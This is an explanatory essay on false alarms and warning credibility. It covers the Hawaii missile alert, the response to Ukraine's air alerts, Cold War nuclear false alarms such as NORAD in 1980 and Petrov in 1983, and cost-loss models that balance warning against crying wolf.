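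### Checking, sheltering and doing nothing

Richard Ling and Brett Oppegaard later questioned 418 people about the alert. Of these, 28% had believed it at first, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it.

Gissing and Avci analysed interviews that 207 recipients had given to the media. They counted 136 people (66%) who took protective action, but this includes people who called or texted others. About a third (70 people) were in the three categories that involved seeking shelter. Similarly, most people surveyed by DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) for *Death was not in the agenda for the day* looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Neither sample was representative, because journalists look for people with a story to tell and DeYoung's team recruited volunteers through social media and email.

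Twenty-six of Gissing and Avci's interviewees checked the alert on social media, 16 searched websites, 16 listened for sirens, and only three called the authorities. Another 64 seem not to have checked it at all. Listening for sirens was a good but imperfect test. A real attack should have set them off, and the state had not activated them, but some Oahu residents reported hearing sirens anyway.

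Thirty-six interviewees said they had believed the alert because of the tension with North Korea. That was reasonable, since security experts had put the chance of war at between 15% and 50% in a newspaper article six weeks earlier (cited by Gissing and Avci).

Of the 16 people who did nothing, seven thought nothing would help, four dismissed the alert because they heard no sirens, two thought the missile would miss or that the military would shoot it down, and two took the alert for a hoax. So at least seven did nothing for a reason unrelated to whether they believed the warning, like the mobile-home residents in Georgia who had nowhere to shelter from a tornado. Eighteen interviewees said they had not known what to do.

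Checking was riskier than it looks in hindsight. The agency did not publicly deny the threat until 13 minutes after the alert, and by then a real missile might already have struck while people waited outdoors for an official answer. But people could check while sheltering, since someone in an inner room could still look at a phone.

McGinnis told the Senate that the alert caused "widespread panic", but hardly anyone used the word "panic" with a University of Delaware interviewer who arrived two days after the alert. People mostly described confusion during the alert and frustration afterwards. Of the media interviewees who described their feelings, 51 said they had been fearful, 21 panicked and 13 calm.

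### Anxiety and trust after the alert

Officials immediately expected a cry-wolf effect. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged on the day of the false alert that false alarms can erode public confidence. The FCC's chairman said false alarms make alerts less effective in real emergencies, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018).

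The best evidence on anxiety comes from Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver's analysis of more than a million tweets. The British Psychological Society reports that they tracked almost 15,000 users who followed Hawaiian organisations' accounts, from six weeks before the alert to three weeks after it. Words expressing anxiety remained more common for days after the all-clear. The increase was largest among users who had seemed least anxious beforehand, though some of this may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time.

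The evidence on trust is weaker. Murthy and colleagues compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards they also blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to shelter, and asked how they could trust the next alert. Murthy and colleagues did not report how many tweets expressed distrust, and they collected tweets by keyword, so some may have come from people who were not in Hawaii.

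Some people in DeYoung's survey said they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies. Respondents also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false alarm may have reduced trust in missile warnings but not in other kinds. However, nobody had asked respondents before January 2018, and Hawaiians may always have trusted tsunami warnings more because they have seen tsunamis.

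None of these studies observed what people did at a later alert. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019) came closest. It surveyed 209 Oahu residents over six to eight weeks after the alert and concluded that the alert seemed to have encouraged some groups to prepare for disasters. People who had become more anxious because of the alert were more likely to have made and practised an emergency plan. The survey measured behaviour rather than intention, but the behaviour was self-reported, the sample was not random, and having a plan is not the same as obeying an alert. A later alarm did occur in September 2019, when sirens went off by accident during police training on Oahu. Residents were confused and frightened, which suggests that they had not learned to ignore alarms, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

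### Ukraine's air alerts

Hawaii had one false alert and no attack. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) studied 3,256 airstrike alerts in Ukraine between March and September 2022. People received the alerts through sirens, social media and a phone app developed with government support. Half the alerts lasted an hour or more.

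The researchers used anonymous location records from about 17 million devices, roughly 60% of the mobile devices in the country. For each alert, they compared how far devices in the region moved each minute, from 10 minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady before the alert and rose sharply after it. The alert probably caused the change, since people would have moved earlier if they had already seen or heard an attack coming.

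The response was strong from March to June and much weaker from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested whether people moved less because they had found better ways to protect themselves. If people had switched to underground shelters close by, their phones should have moved downward more in the later months. But phones moved downward after alerts in March and April and hardly at all by the end. If people had begun sheltering at home behind two walls, as the government advised, the response should have weakened less among those who were out. It weakened by almost the same amount for devices at least 100 metres from home.

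These tests aren't conclusive, because phones measure altitude poorly and may lose their satellite signal underground. But both tests are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

### Lost belief, lost attention or learned safety

The cry-wolf effect was probably not the main cause of the decline in response, although many alerts were followed by no attack in the region. Van Dijcke and colleagues split the alerts by how often recent ones in the same place had been false. If false alarms had caused the decline, it should have been smaller where alerts had been more accurate, but the response fell about as much in both groups. The more accurate group still had some false alarms, so the test doesn't rule out some effect.

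After April, the response fell further among people who had spent a long time under alerts in the previous three weeks than among those who had spent a short time. In March and April, the two groups had responded alike. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause, which they say could also be described as growing used to the risk.

People who have grown used to a risk may still be able to attend to it. A Ukrainian who stays at her desk during an alert may have heard it, believed it and decided that it probably did not concern her. The study's figures imply about 3,600 recorded civilian casualties in the period, or roughly one for each alert. In a region of a million people, this would give each resident about a one-in-a-million chance of being hurt per alert, though attacks were heavier in some places than others and not every casualty followed an alert. Even when an alert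 correctly warns of an attack, almost everyone who hears it will be unhurt.

Someone who has sat through a hundred such alerts unharmed has learned something true about her own risk and about how much work and sleep she loses by sheltering. The test of false alarms could not detect this learning, because it measured whether an attack reached the area, not whether the people there were in much danger. People with long exposure to alerts would learn this faster, so the researchers' main evidence for fatigue also fits this explanation. Dillon's experiments suggest that hurricane near misses may have a similar effect.

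Two other results indicate that people were still weighing the danger. People 275 km from the front line responded about half as strongly as those beside it, even within the same alert region. On days when the government also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, such as around Independence Day, the response was about 50% larger than for similar alerts in the same months. People who had stopped noticing alerts would be unlikely to react this way. However, the days with nationwide warnings were unusual, and people may have been more careful for other reasons.

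The University of St. Gallen's *How to best evacuate civilians during war* (2025) describes a study of government messages urging Ukrainians to evacuate, and notes that people at risk often hesitate to leave. Leaving home is a much bigger sacrifice than spending an hour in a shelter, so this hesitation is not further evidence of siren fatigue.

### Casualties prevented and not prevented

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that movement after alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, compared with nobody moving. The estimate falls to 1,269 if people without alerts would still have sheltered as much as they did in the last three months. The article gives these as 45% and 35% of casualties, but those are percentages of the roughly 3,600 casualties that actually occurred. Without any movement there would have been about 5,200, so by the larger estimate alerts prevented about 31% of them. The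 same calculation gives about 26% for the smaller estimate.

They also estimate that 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months would not have occurred if people had kept responding as they did at first. This is one of the few attempts to estimate the casualties from a declining response to warnings that were often correct.

Both estimates are based on the assumption that movement protects people. In data from the early months, the researchers found fewer casualties after alerts when people moved more, and they applied this relationship to the whole period. But areas where people moved more may also have had better shelters or lighter attacks. If people later learned which places were safe and stayed in them, their lack of movement would have led to fewer deaths than the model implies.

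Responding to fewer alerts over time can be reasonable for each person and still lead to more deaths overall. In the region of a million people, everyone has to give up an hour per alert to avoid perhaps one casualty, and many would refuse if they worked out the tradeoff for themselves. Narrower alerts would disrupt fewer people who are in little danger, but might leave out someone in greater danger.

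### What makes a correction work

After a mistaken alert, the people responsible can try to repair the damage by quickly correcting the alert, explaining its cause and fixing what went wrong. No study of the Hawaii alert compared people who received different corrections, so the evidence for each step is indirect.

The evidence is strongest for correcting a false alert quickly. The delay in correcting the Hawaii alert was among the most common complaints in both the tweets and the media interviews. Three days after that alert, Japan's public broadcaster NHK mistakenly told 300,000 users of its news service that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile. NHK corrected the error within five minutes, and the public reaction was milder than in Hawaii. The comparison is rough, because NHK's alert reached far fewer people and did not come from the government.

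McGinnis recommended that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the false alert. In Hawaii, Twitter users could learn that the alert was false long before people who had only the message on their phones. People narrowed this gap by passing the news on. In DeYoung's survey, 16% of respondents had seen and shared a tweet from Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, who denied the threat a minute before the agency did.

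People are more likely to draw the right conclusion from a false alarm when they are told its cause. The Hawaii alert was evidence of poor procedures, but not that the military's sensors mistake other things for missiles. Residents could make this distinction only if they knew what had happened, and the first explanations were incomplete. The agency blamed human error, and the speaker of the state's House of Representatives said that someone had apparently pushed the wrong button. The public learned 17 days later that the officer said he had believed the attack was real. The earlier finding that drivers tolerate false alarms better when they recognise the cause suggests that a full account on the first day would have helped.

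Explaining a mistaken alert can't restore much trust if the mistake could easily happen again. If a missile attack on Hawaii occurred once in 1,000 years and a mistaken alert once in ten, about 1% of alerts would be real. If better procedures reduced mistaken alerts to one in 100 years, the share would rise to about 9%, even if detection didn't improve. Going to an inner room for a few minutes would be worthwhile even at 1%, but people would have a much better reason to do it at 9%. They would have to know about the new procedures, however, because the alert itself would look the same.

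The agency began requiring two officers for every alert and test, prepared a template for corrections, and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. In July 2018 the FCC required broadcasters and other participants in the emergency system to report false alerts to it, and set up procedures for public tests that imitate a real emergency. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii proposed a law that would leave missile warnings to the federal government.

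Hawaii also suspended its missile drills, and in March 2018 it dropped the monthly test of its attack siren. These changes made another accident less likely but gave people less practice. McGinnis recommended that agencies rehearse on a closed test system that can't send alerts to the public. That would keep staff in practice, but it would not help residents who had not known where to shelter in January.

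## False alarms of nuclear attack and the case for disbelief

The people who received Hawaii's false alert could do little more than take shelter. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack belong to a chain of command that can respond by firing missiles, which nobody can call back. Between 1979 and 1995, American and Russian warning systems raised several false alarms of attack.

### From a missile launch to a decision

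In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe the American system at the time the Senate asked them to investigate two false alarms. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a rising missile's exhaust, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, something that causes a false detection in one should not cause a false detection in the other.

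Satellites that watch for missile launches face the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that an American satellite sweeps a line of about 6,000 infrared sensors across the Earth every ten seconds and reports any signal above a set strength. Computers compare each signal with the one from ten seconds earlier, because a missile will have moved and a sunlit cloud will have barely moved. The sensors use wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs, which suppresses reflected sunlight but also hides a missile for about the first minute of its flight.

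In 1980 the data went to four command posts. The most important were NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that judged whether an attack was under way, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. The others were at the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. When something looked ambiguous or threatening, the duty officers held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

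A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a submarine-launched one can take much less. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, put it at three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The deadline comes from launch on warning, the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming ones can destroy them in their silos. Blair described the process as "going to war by checklist", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007).

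### Thousands of conferences and no attack

Hart and Goldwater counted how often the command posts had conferred.

| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless events the sensors had picked up, or with changes to the sensors. There were 147 possible threats, or nearly two a week. Only four alarms in this period led to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

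| Threat assessment conference | Cause |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, and one seemed to threaten North America |
| 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed |

In the October case, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to say that a submarine had fired a missile off Oregon. He called the experience "chilling" and said it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In the March case, the sensors correctly detected a launch of real missiles, but the suspicion of an attack was false. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment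 Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### Training data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and the commands called off the alert.

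NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the test data somehow moved into the live warning display. Journalists heard that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander could not reproduce the failure and told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980).

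Accounts also differ on how seriously people took the alarm. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that officials had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. The briefers had an interest in saying so, but their version better explains why nobody convened a missile attack conference.

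In Gates's account, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, did believe the warning. Odom woke him to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so the details may be unreliable. If it is broadly right, NORAD's doubts took several minutes to reach Brzezinski, who was about to advise the president.

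### The faulty chip, June 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is better documented. Four days later, Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent Carter a memo, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), with a detailed chronology.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and soon afterwards 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
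| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer called a missile display conference |
| 12–32 | The display changed to 220 missiles that had all supposedly landed, and the duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and looked normal, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

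Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because a threat assessment conference automatically triggered its departure.

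NORAD installed a program to catch the error, but it failed to stop a second false alarm on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Later changes gave the test message a different format and let NORAD see what it was transmitting. SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now usually had to compare NORAD's data with data arriving directly from the sensors.

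### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". Within minutes the system had reported five missiles from the United States and rated the warning's reliability as "highest".

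Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that missiles would show up against black space. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew the system's weaknesses. The Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and the London think tank Chatham House reports that Petrov had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Radar operators told him they had seen no missiles. He explained in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he even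 distrusted the high reliability rating, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that any signal could pass them all under those conditions.

### Petrov's reasons as a calculation

Bayes' theorem can show how much each reason should have counted. In the version for odds, the odds of an attack after some piece of evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if false alarm).

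These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of an American surprise attack was 1% a year, an attack was certain to set off the alarm, and a system this new would raise one serious false alarm a year. An alarm would then be 100 times as likely to be false as true.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it in an attack | Chance of seeing it in a false alarm | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
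|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm itself | — | — | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Only five missiles | 1% | 50% | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| No radar detection after 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| No radar detection after 20 minutes | 5% | 100% | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |

The probability of a real attack is low mainly because attacks are so rare compared with false alarms. That rarity alone brings the probability down to 1%, before considering the number of missiles. If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, and half of all false alarms did the same, the probability would still have been only about 2%. This matters because the false alarms at NORAD did show hundreds or thousands of missiles, so American officers could not have reasoned, as Petrov did, that there were too few for a real attack.

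The missile count would have mattered more if the warning system had been proven reliable. If serious false alarms came once in 50 years, the alarm alone would mean a 33% chance of attack, and seeing only five missiles would reduce that to 1%. This reasoning depends on Petrov's assumption that nobody would start a war with five missiles, but a real attack might begin with a few missiles meant to blind the radars.

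The lack of radar confirmation, which many accounts emphasise, was almost no evidence of a false alarm when Petrov made his decision. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that took about 30 minutes to arrive, so they would have detected nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had ten minutes to decide. Radar silence became strong evidence only later, and Petrov told the BBC he felt sure after 23 minutes.

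Petrov put the odds at 50-50, far above any figure in the table. To reach that figure after allowing for the small number of missiles, he would have had to start out about 98% sure of an attack. More likely, he was describing how uncertain he felt. But if he did think the odds were even, he expressed more certainty to his superiors than he had when he reported a malfunction.

### What Petrov did and did not prevent

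Petrov phoned headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned. In the popular version, he withheld the alarm and so prevented a retaliatory strike. The BBC's article says Soviet protocol was to retaliate and that he decided not to report the missiles, although it also describes his phone call.

Petrov probably could not have concealed the alarm. According to Russia Matters, the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, and Forden and colleagues considered this possible. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, says Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Had Soviet leaders believed the warning, they would first have issued a preliminary command that only made it possible to transmit a launch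 order. According to Podvig, they would have fired only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

Chatham House says the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war, given the tension that year. But it accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning alone, which makes war less likely. Podvig's account of the procedures is more convincing, though nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed them.

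Petrov's report was still useful, because it gave his superiors an expert's reason to doubt the computer. Podvig says it took "courage and guts" to contradict a system that the Soviet military was so proud of. Petrov received a reprimand for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. He said in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues show that its upper stages came into radar view at about the speeds and heights expected of a Trident's. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding on that path could have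 blinded the radars before a larger attack.

Norway had notified Russia in a letter dated 21 December 1994, but apparently the radar crews never learned of it. Russian commanders could tell from satellites monitoring the American missile fields that no land-based missiles had taken off. The satellites could not detect Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic or Pacific, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

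No official record of the Russian response is public, and accounts of the danger vary widely. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) contrasts such claims with Russian accounts that officers quickly saw the rocket posed no threat. Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10 and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya had made his army look weak.

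### Sound judgement, luck or habit

Hart and Goldwater thought the 1980 alarms showed the system working, because people had recognised the machines' mistake before doing anything irrevocable. The cost-loss rule supports those people's disbelief. Starting bomber engines does little harm and could save the aircraft, so it makes sense even when an attack is very unlikely. Launching missiles on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, while launching them on a true one would save some weapons from destruction on the ground but would not stop the incoming missiles. If a mistaken launch would do 100 times as much harm as a correct one would prevent, launching makes sense only when the probability of a real attack is above about 99%.

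Defenders of launch on warning reply that its main benefit is deterrence, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. This argument supports having the option but gives little reason to use it on a doubtful alarm.

The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he tested two theories of accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons: that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, and that small faults in complex systems will eventually combine in unforeseen ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the alarms, or if there had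 been a crisis, commanders might have sent bombers into the air or done something worse.

The records support much of this. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, and its superiors had refused for lack of money. The 1980 false warning came from a message meant to make the system safer. The faulty chip also produced numbers that were easy to disbelieve, such as 220 missiles that had supposedly landed, though no one had noticed any impacts. A fault that displayed a steady and plausible attack would have been harder to dismiss, although the sensors would still have shown nothing.

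*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that Sagan did not have documents that the government has since declassified. Brown's memo to Carter makes officials look less complacent than Sagan suggests, since Brown called the situation "very serious" and said the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. But he also advised fixing the problem "with a minimum of publicity".

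Brown also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the duty officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Officers who had examined nearly two possible threats a week, and found every one harmless, had good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. An enemy could exploit this by causing false alarms before an attack, much as intruders can hide among the alerts that security analysts habitually dismiss.

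There is no direct evidence that officers had become too sceptical, because no real attack ever tested them. Their good record does not settle the question, since an officer who called every possible threat false without looking would also have a good record. If a real attack had a 1% chance of occurring each year, that officer would be right about 9,800 times for each mistake. The officers' actions are better evidence, and they suggest that officers still took alarms seriously. In June 1980 they checked the sensors while SAC prepared its bombers to escape.

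### Alarms that people survived

Every false alarm in this history ended without a launch. If one had ended in nuclear war, many of the people who might have studied it would be dead and many of the records destroyed. Anyone looking back therefore sees a run of successes, whether the system was safe or lucky.

The record is also short. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a risk q of leading to war, the chance of surviving all of them would have been (1 − q)⁴, which is 96% if q was 1% and 66% if q was 10%. So even if we ignore the selection problem, we can't tell from four survivals whether the system was fairly safe or very dangerous. Forden and colleagues similarly point out that the good outcome in 1995 did not guarantee another.

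A more useful measure of how close each alarm came to war is how many safeguards stood between it and a launch, and how many of them failed. By this measure, the June 1980 alarms were not very close, because the sensors, NORAD's own screens and the duty officers all contradicted the false display. The Soviet alarm of 1983 had fewer checks against it in its first minutes. This method can only cover the alarms that become known, however. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's 1983 alarm secret until the 1990s, and worse cases may still be secret.

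### When to wait for a second source

Insisting on corroboration before acting makes most sense when the response can't be undone, the second source is independent of the first, and waiting does little harm. A nuclear launch can't be undone, but the other two conditions are harder to judge.

Two warning sources are independent only if the same fault would not affect both. Petrov checked other satellites in the same network, and their readings matched the warning, according to Chatham House. This was a poor check because the satellites shared a design and a computer system. The next year the Soviet Union seems to have begun using a satellite in a different kind of orbit as a backup, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms in both at once. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one occasion in 100. If they are fully independent, their false alarms will coincide once in 10,000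 occasions. If half the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also affects the second, they will coincide about once in 200.

A second source must also be able to detect the danger by the time someone has to decide. Soviet radars could not yet have confirmed or refuted the alarm when Petrov phoned headquarters, and in 1995 Russia's satellites could rule out an attack from American silos but not from submarines. International tension cannot replace a second sensor because, although it makes an attack more likely, it does not show whether a particular signal comes from a missile or a cloud.

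The danger of waiting to retaliate depends partly on where a country keeps its weapons. The Canadian Pugwash Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, proposes that no country retaliate until a nuclear weapon has exploded. Waiting would remove the risk of starting a war over a false warning. A country gives up little by waiting if enough of its weapons would survive on submarines, but much more if most of them are in silos. Someone must also survive to give the order. Forden and colleagues estimated that submarine missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radars detected them. In response to this threat, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that a few officers in a deep bunker could use to launch missiles if their leaders were dead. Perimeter reduced the pressure to act on a warning, but it also left the decision to very few people.

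There is less need to wait when a response can be undone, and SAC was right to have crews start their engines before anyone was sure. Even such precautions carry some risk, because the other side may mistake them for preparations to attack. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm of November 1979 had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could start a chain reaction of Soviet and American alerts. One official would not assure them that it couldn't, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

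## When withholding a warning preserves credibility

Officers at NORAD could check a doubtful alarm against data from other sensors before acting on it. A forecaster with weak evidence of a coming flood may have nothing to check it against before deciding whether to warn people. Under the cost-loss rule, she should warn whenever the probability of a flood exceeds C/L, but that rule considers each warning in isolation. If a false alarm makes people slower to respond next time, she might save more lives in the long run by staying silent when the evidence is weakest.

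### Alarms that people remember

Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, built this effect into a method for evaluating warning systems. Her model covers both the quality of the signals and how people's memory of earlier alerts affects their response. She used it to study the trade-off between false alerts and lead time, the time between the warning and the danger.

Lead time matters because many dangers build up gradually. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell gives the example of a home smoke detector. People may switch off a detector that is too sensitive, but with one that isn't sensitive enough, the fire may get out of hand before anyone acts. Suppose the smoke from a fire doubles every minute and becomes deadly at 32 units. An alarm set at 2 units gives people four minutes to get out, while one set at 8 units gives them only two, even if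 it still sounds in every fire. Paté-Cornell recommends a threshold at which people will respond and still have enough time for their response to help.

### A rule for repeated warnings

A small extension of the cost-loss rule captures the main trade-off. As before, p is the probability of the event, L the loss that acting would prevent and C the cost of acting. Let V be the value of future warnings if people respond to them fully, and d the fraction of that response that a false alarm destroys. Warning today gains pL − C on average. But with probability 1 − p the warning is a false alarm, which costs dV. The forecaster should therefore warn if

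pL − C > (1 − p)dV,

which rearranges to

p > (C + dV) / (L + dV).

Suppose L is 100, C is 1 and V is 40. If false alarms do no lasting harm, the threshold is 1%, as in the original rule. If each false alarm reduces the response by 5%, the threshold is 3/102, or about 2.9%. If each reduces it by 20%, the threshold is 9/108, or about 8.3%.

At a flood probability of 5%, for example, a warning gains 4 on average today. If d is 0.2, it also loses 0.95 × 8, or 7.6, by reducing the response to later warnings. The forecaster does better by staying silent, even though one time in 20 a flood will strike people she could have warned.

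The rule is hard to apply because d is rarely known. In the seasonal-forecast game, players whose forecasts were prone to false alarms saw about three more false alarms than players with accurate forecasts, and offered 8% less for protection after a warning, a drop of only 2% to 3% for each extra false alarm. Surveys after real tornado and hurricane warnings have found effects ranging from undetectable to moderate. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also cite a survey in which potential users of seasonal forecasts in Europe were willing to accept many false alarms to hear about extreme conditions. A loss of 20% from a single false alarm therefore looks pessimistic for most public warnings.

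### What later warnings are worth

V depends on how often the danger returns and how long people remember a false alarm. A value of 40 means roughly a 40% chance that a similar flood will threaten while people still hold the false alarm against the forecaster. If floods come once a century and people forget a false alarm within ten years, V is about 10. But if only a correct warning restores their trust, V is close to 100, because they will still distrust the forecaster when the next flood comes, however long that takes.

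V also depends on whether the forecaster will ever use the credibility she saves. Suppose her instruments never show a probability above 5% for this danger. If she waits for 8.3%, she will never warn anyone, so V is zero and she has no reason to wait. With d at 0.2, warning every time would gain about 21 in total before people stopped responding. Staying silent makes sense only if stronger evidence is likely to precede some later flood.

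### Misses and disasters that end later warnings

Silence can also damage credibility, because people may lose trust in a system that failed to warn them. If a miss destroys a fraction m of the response, the threshold becomes

p > (C + dV) / (L + dV + mV).

This slightly favours warning. With d at 0.2, even a miss that halved the response would lower the threshold only from 8.3% to 7.0%, because silence rarely leads to a miss when p is small. Misses also may not reduce response at all. In the seasonal-forecast game, misses lowered players' trust in the forecast, but players spent more on protection afterwards.

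The severity of the disaster matters far more. If a flood would destroy the whole town, nobody would be left to hear a later warning, so L should include the value of later warnings along with everything else the town would lose. If that raises L from 100 to 10,000, the threshold is below 0.1% even when a false alarm reduces the response by a fifth.

| Case | d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
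| Simple rule, V = 40 | 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| People soon forget false alarms, V = 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Only a correct warning restores trust, V = 100 | 1% | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| A miss destroys half the response, V = 40 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| The disaster would end later warnings, L = 10,000, V = 40 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% |

### How intolerance shifts the best threshold

Roulston and Smith took a longer view and looked for the best single threshold to use for all warnings. They assumed that people comply more when the threshold is higher, because fewer alarms are then false. If w is the threshold, the share of people who comply is

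q = w^λ,

where λ measures intolerance of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone always complies. When λ is 1, only 10% comply with warnings issued at a 10% threshold.

In their simplest case, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 1 are equally common. With c standing for C/L, the average cost, as a fraction of L, is

J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2.

The first term is the average loss if nobody ever acts, the second is the cost of acting, and the third is the loss that acting prevents. If λ is 1 and acting costs almost nothing, J is lowest when w is 1/√3, or about 58%. The ordinary cost-loss rule would put the threshold close to zero.

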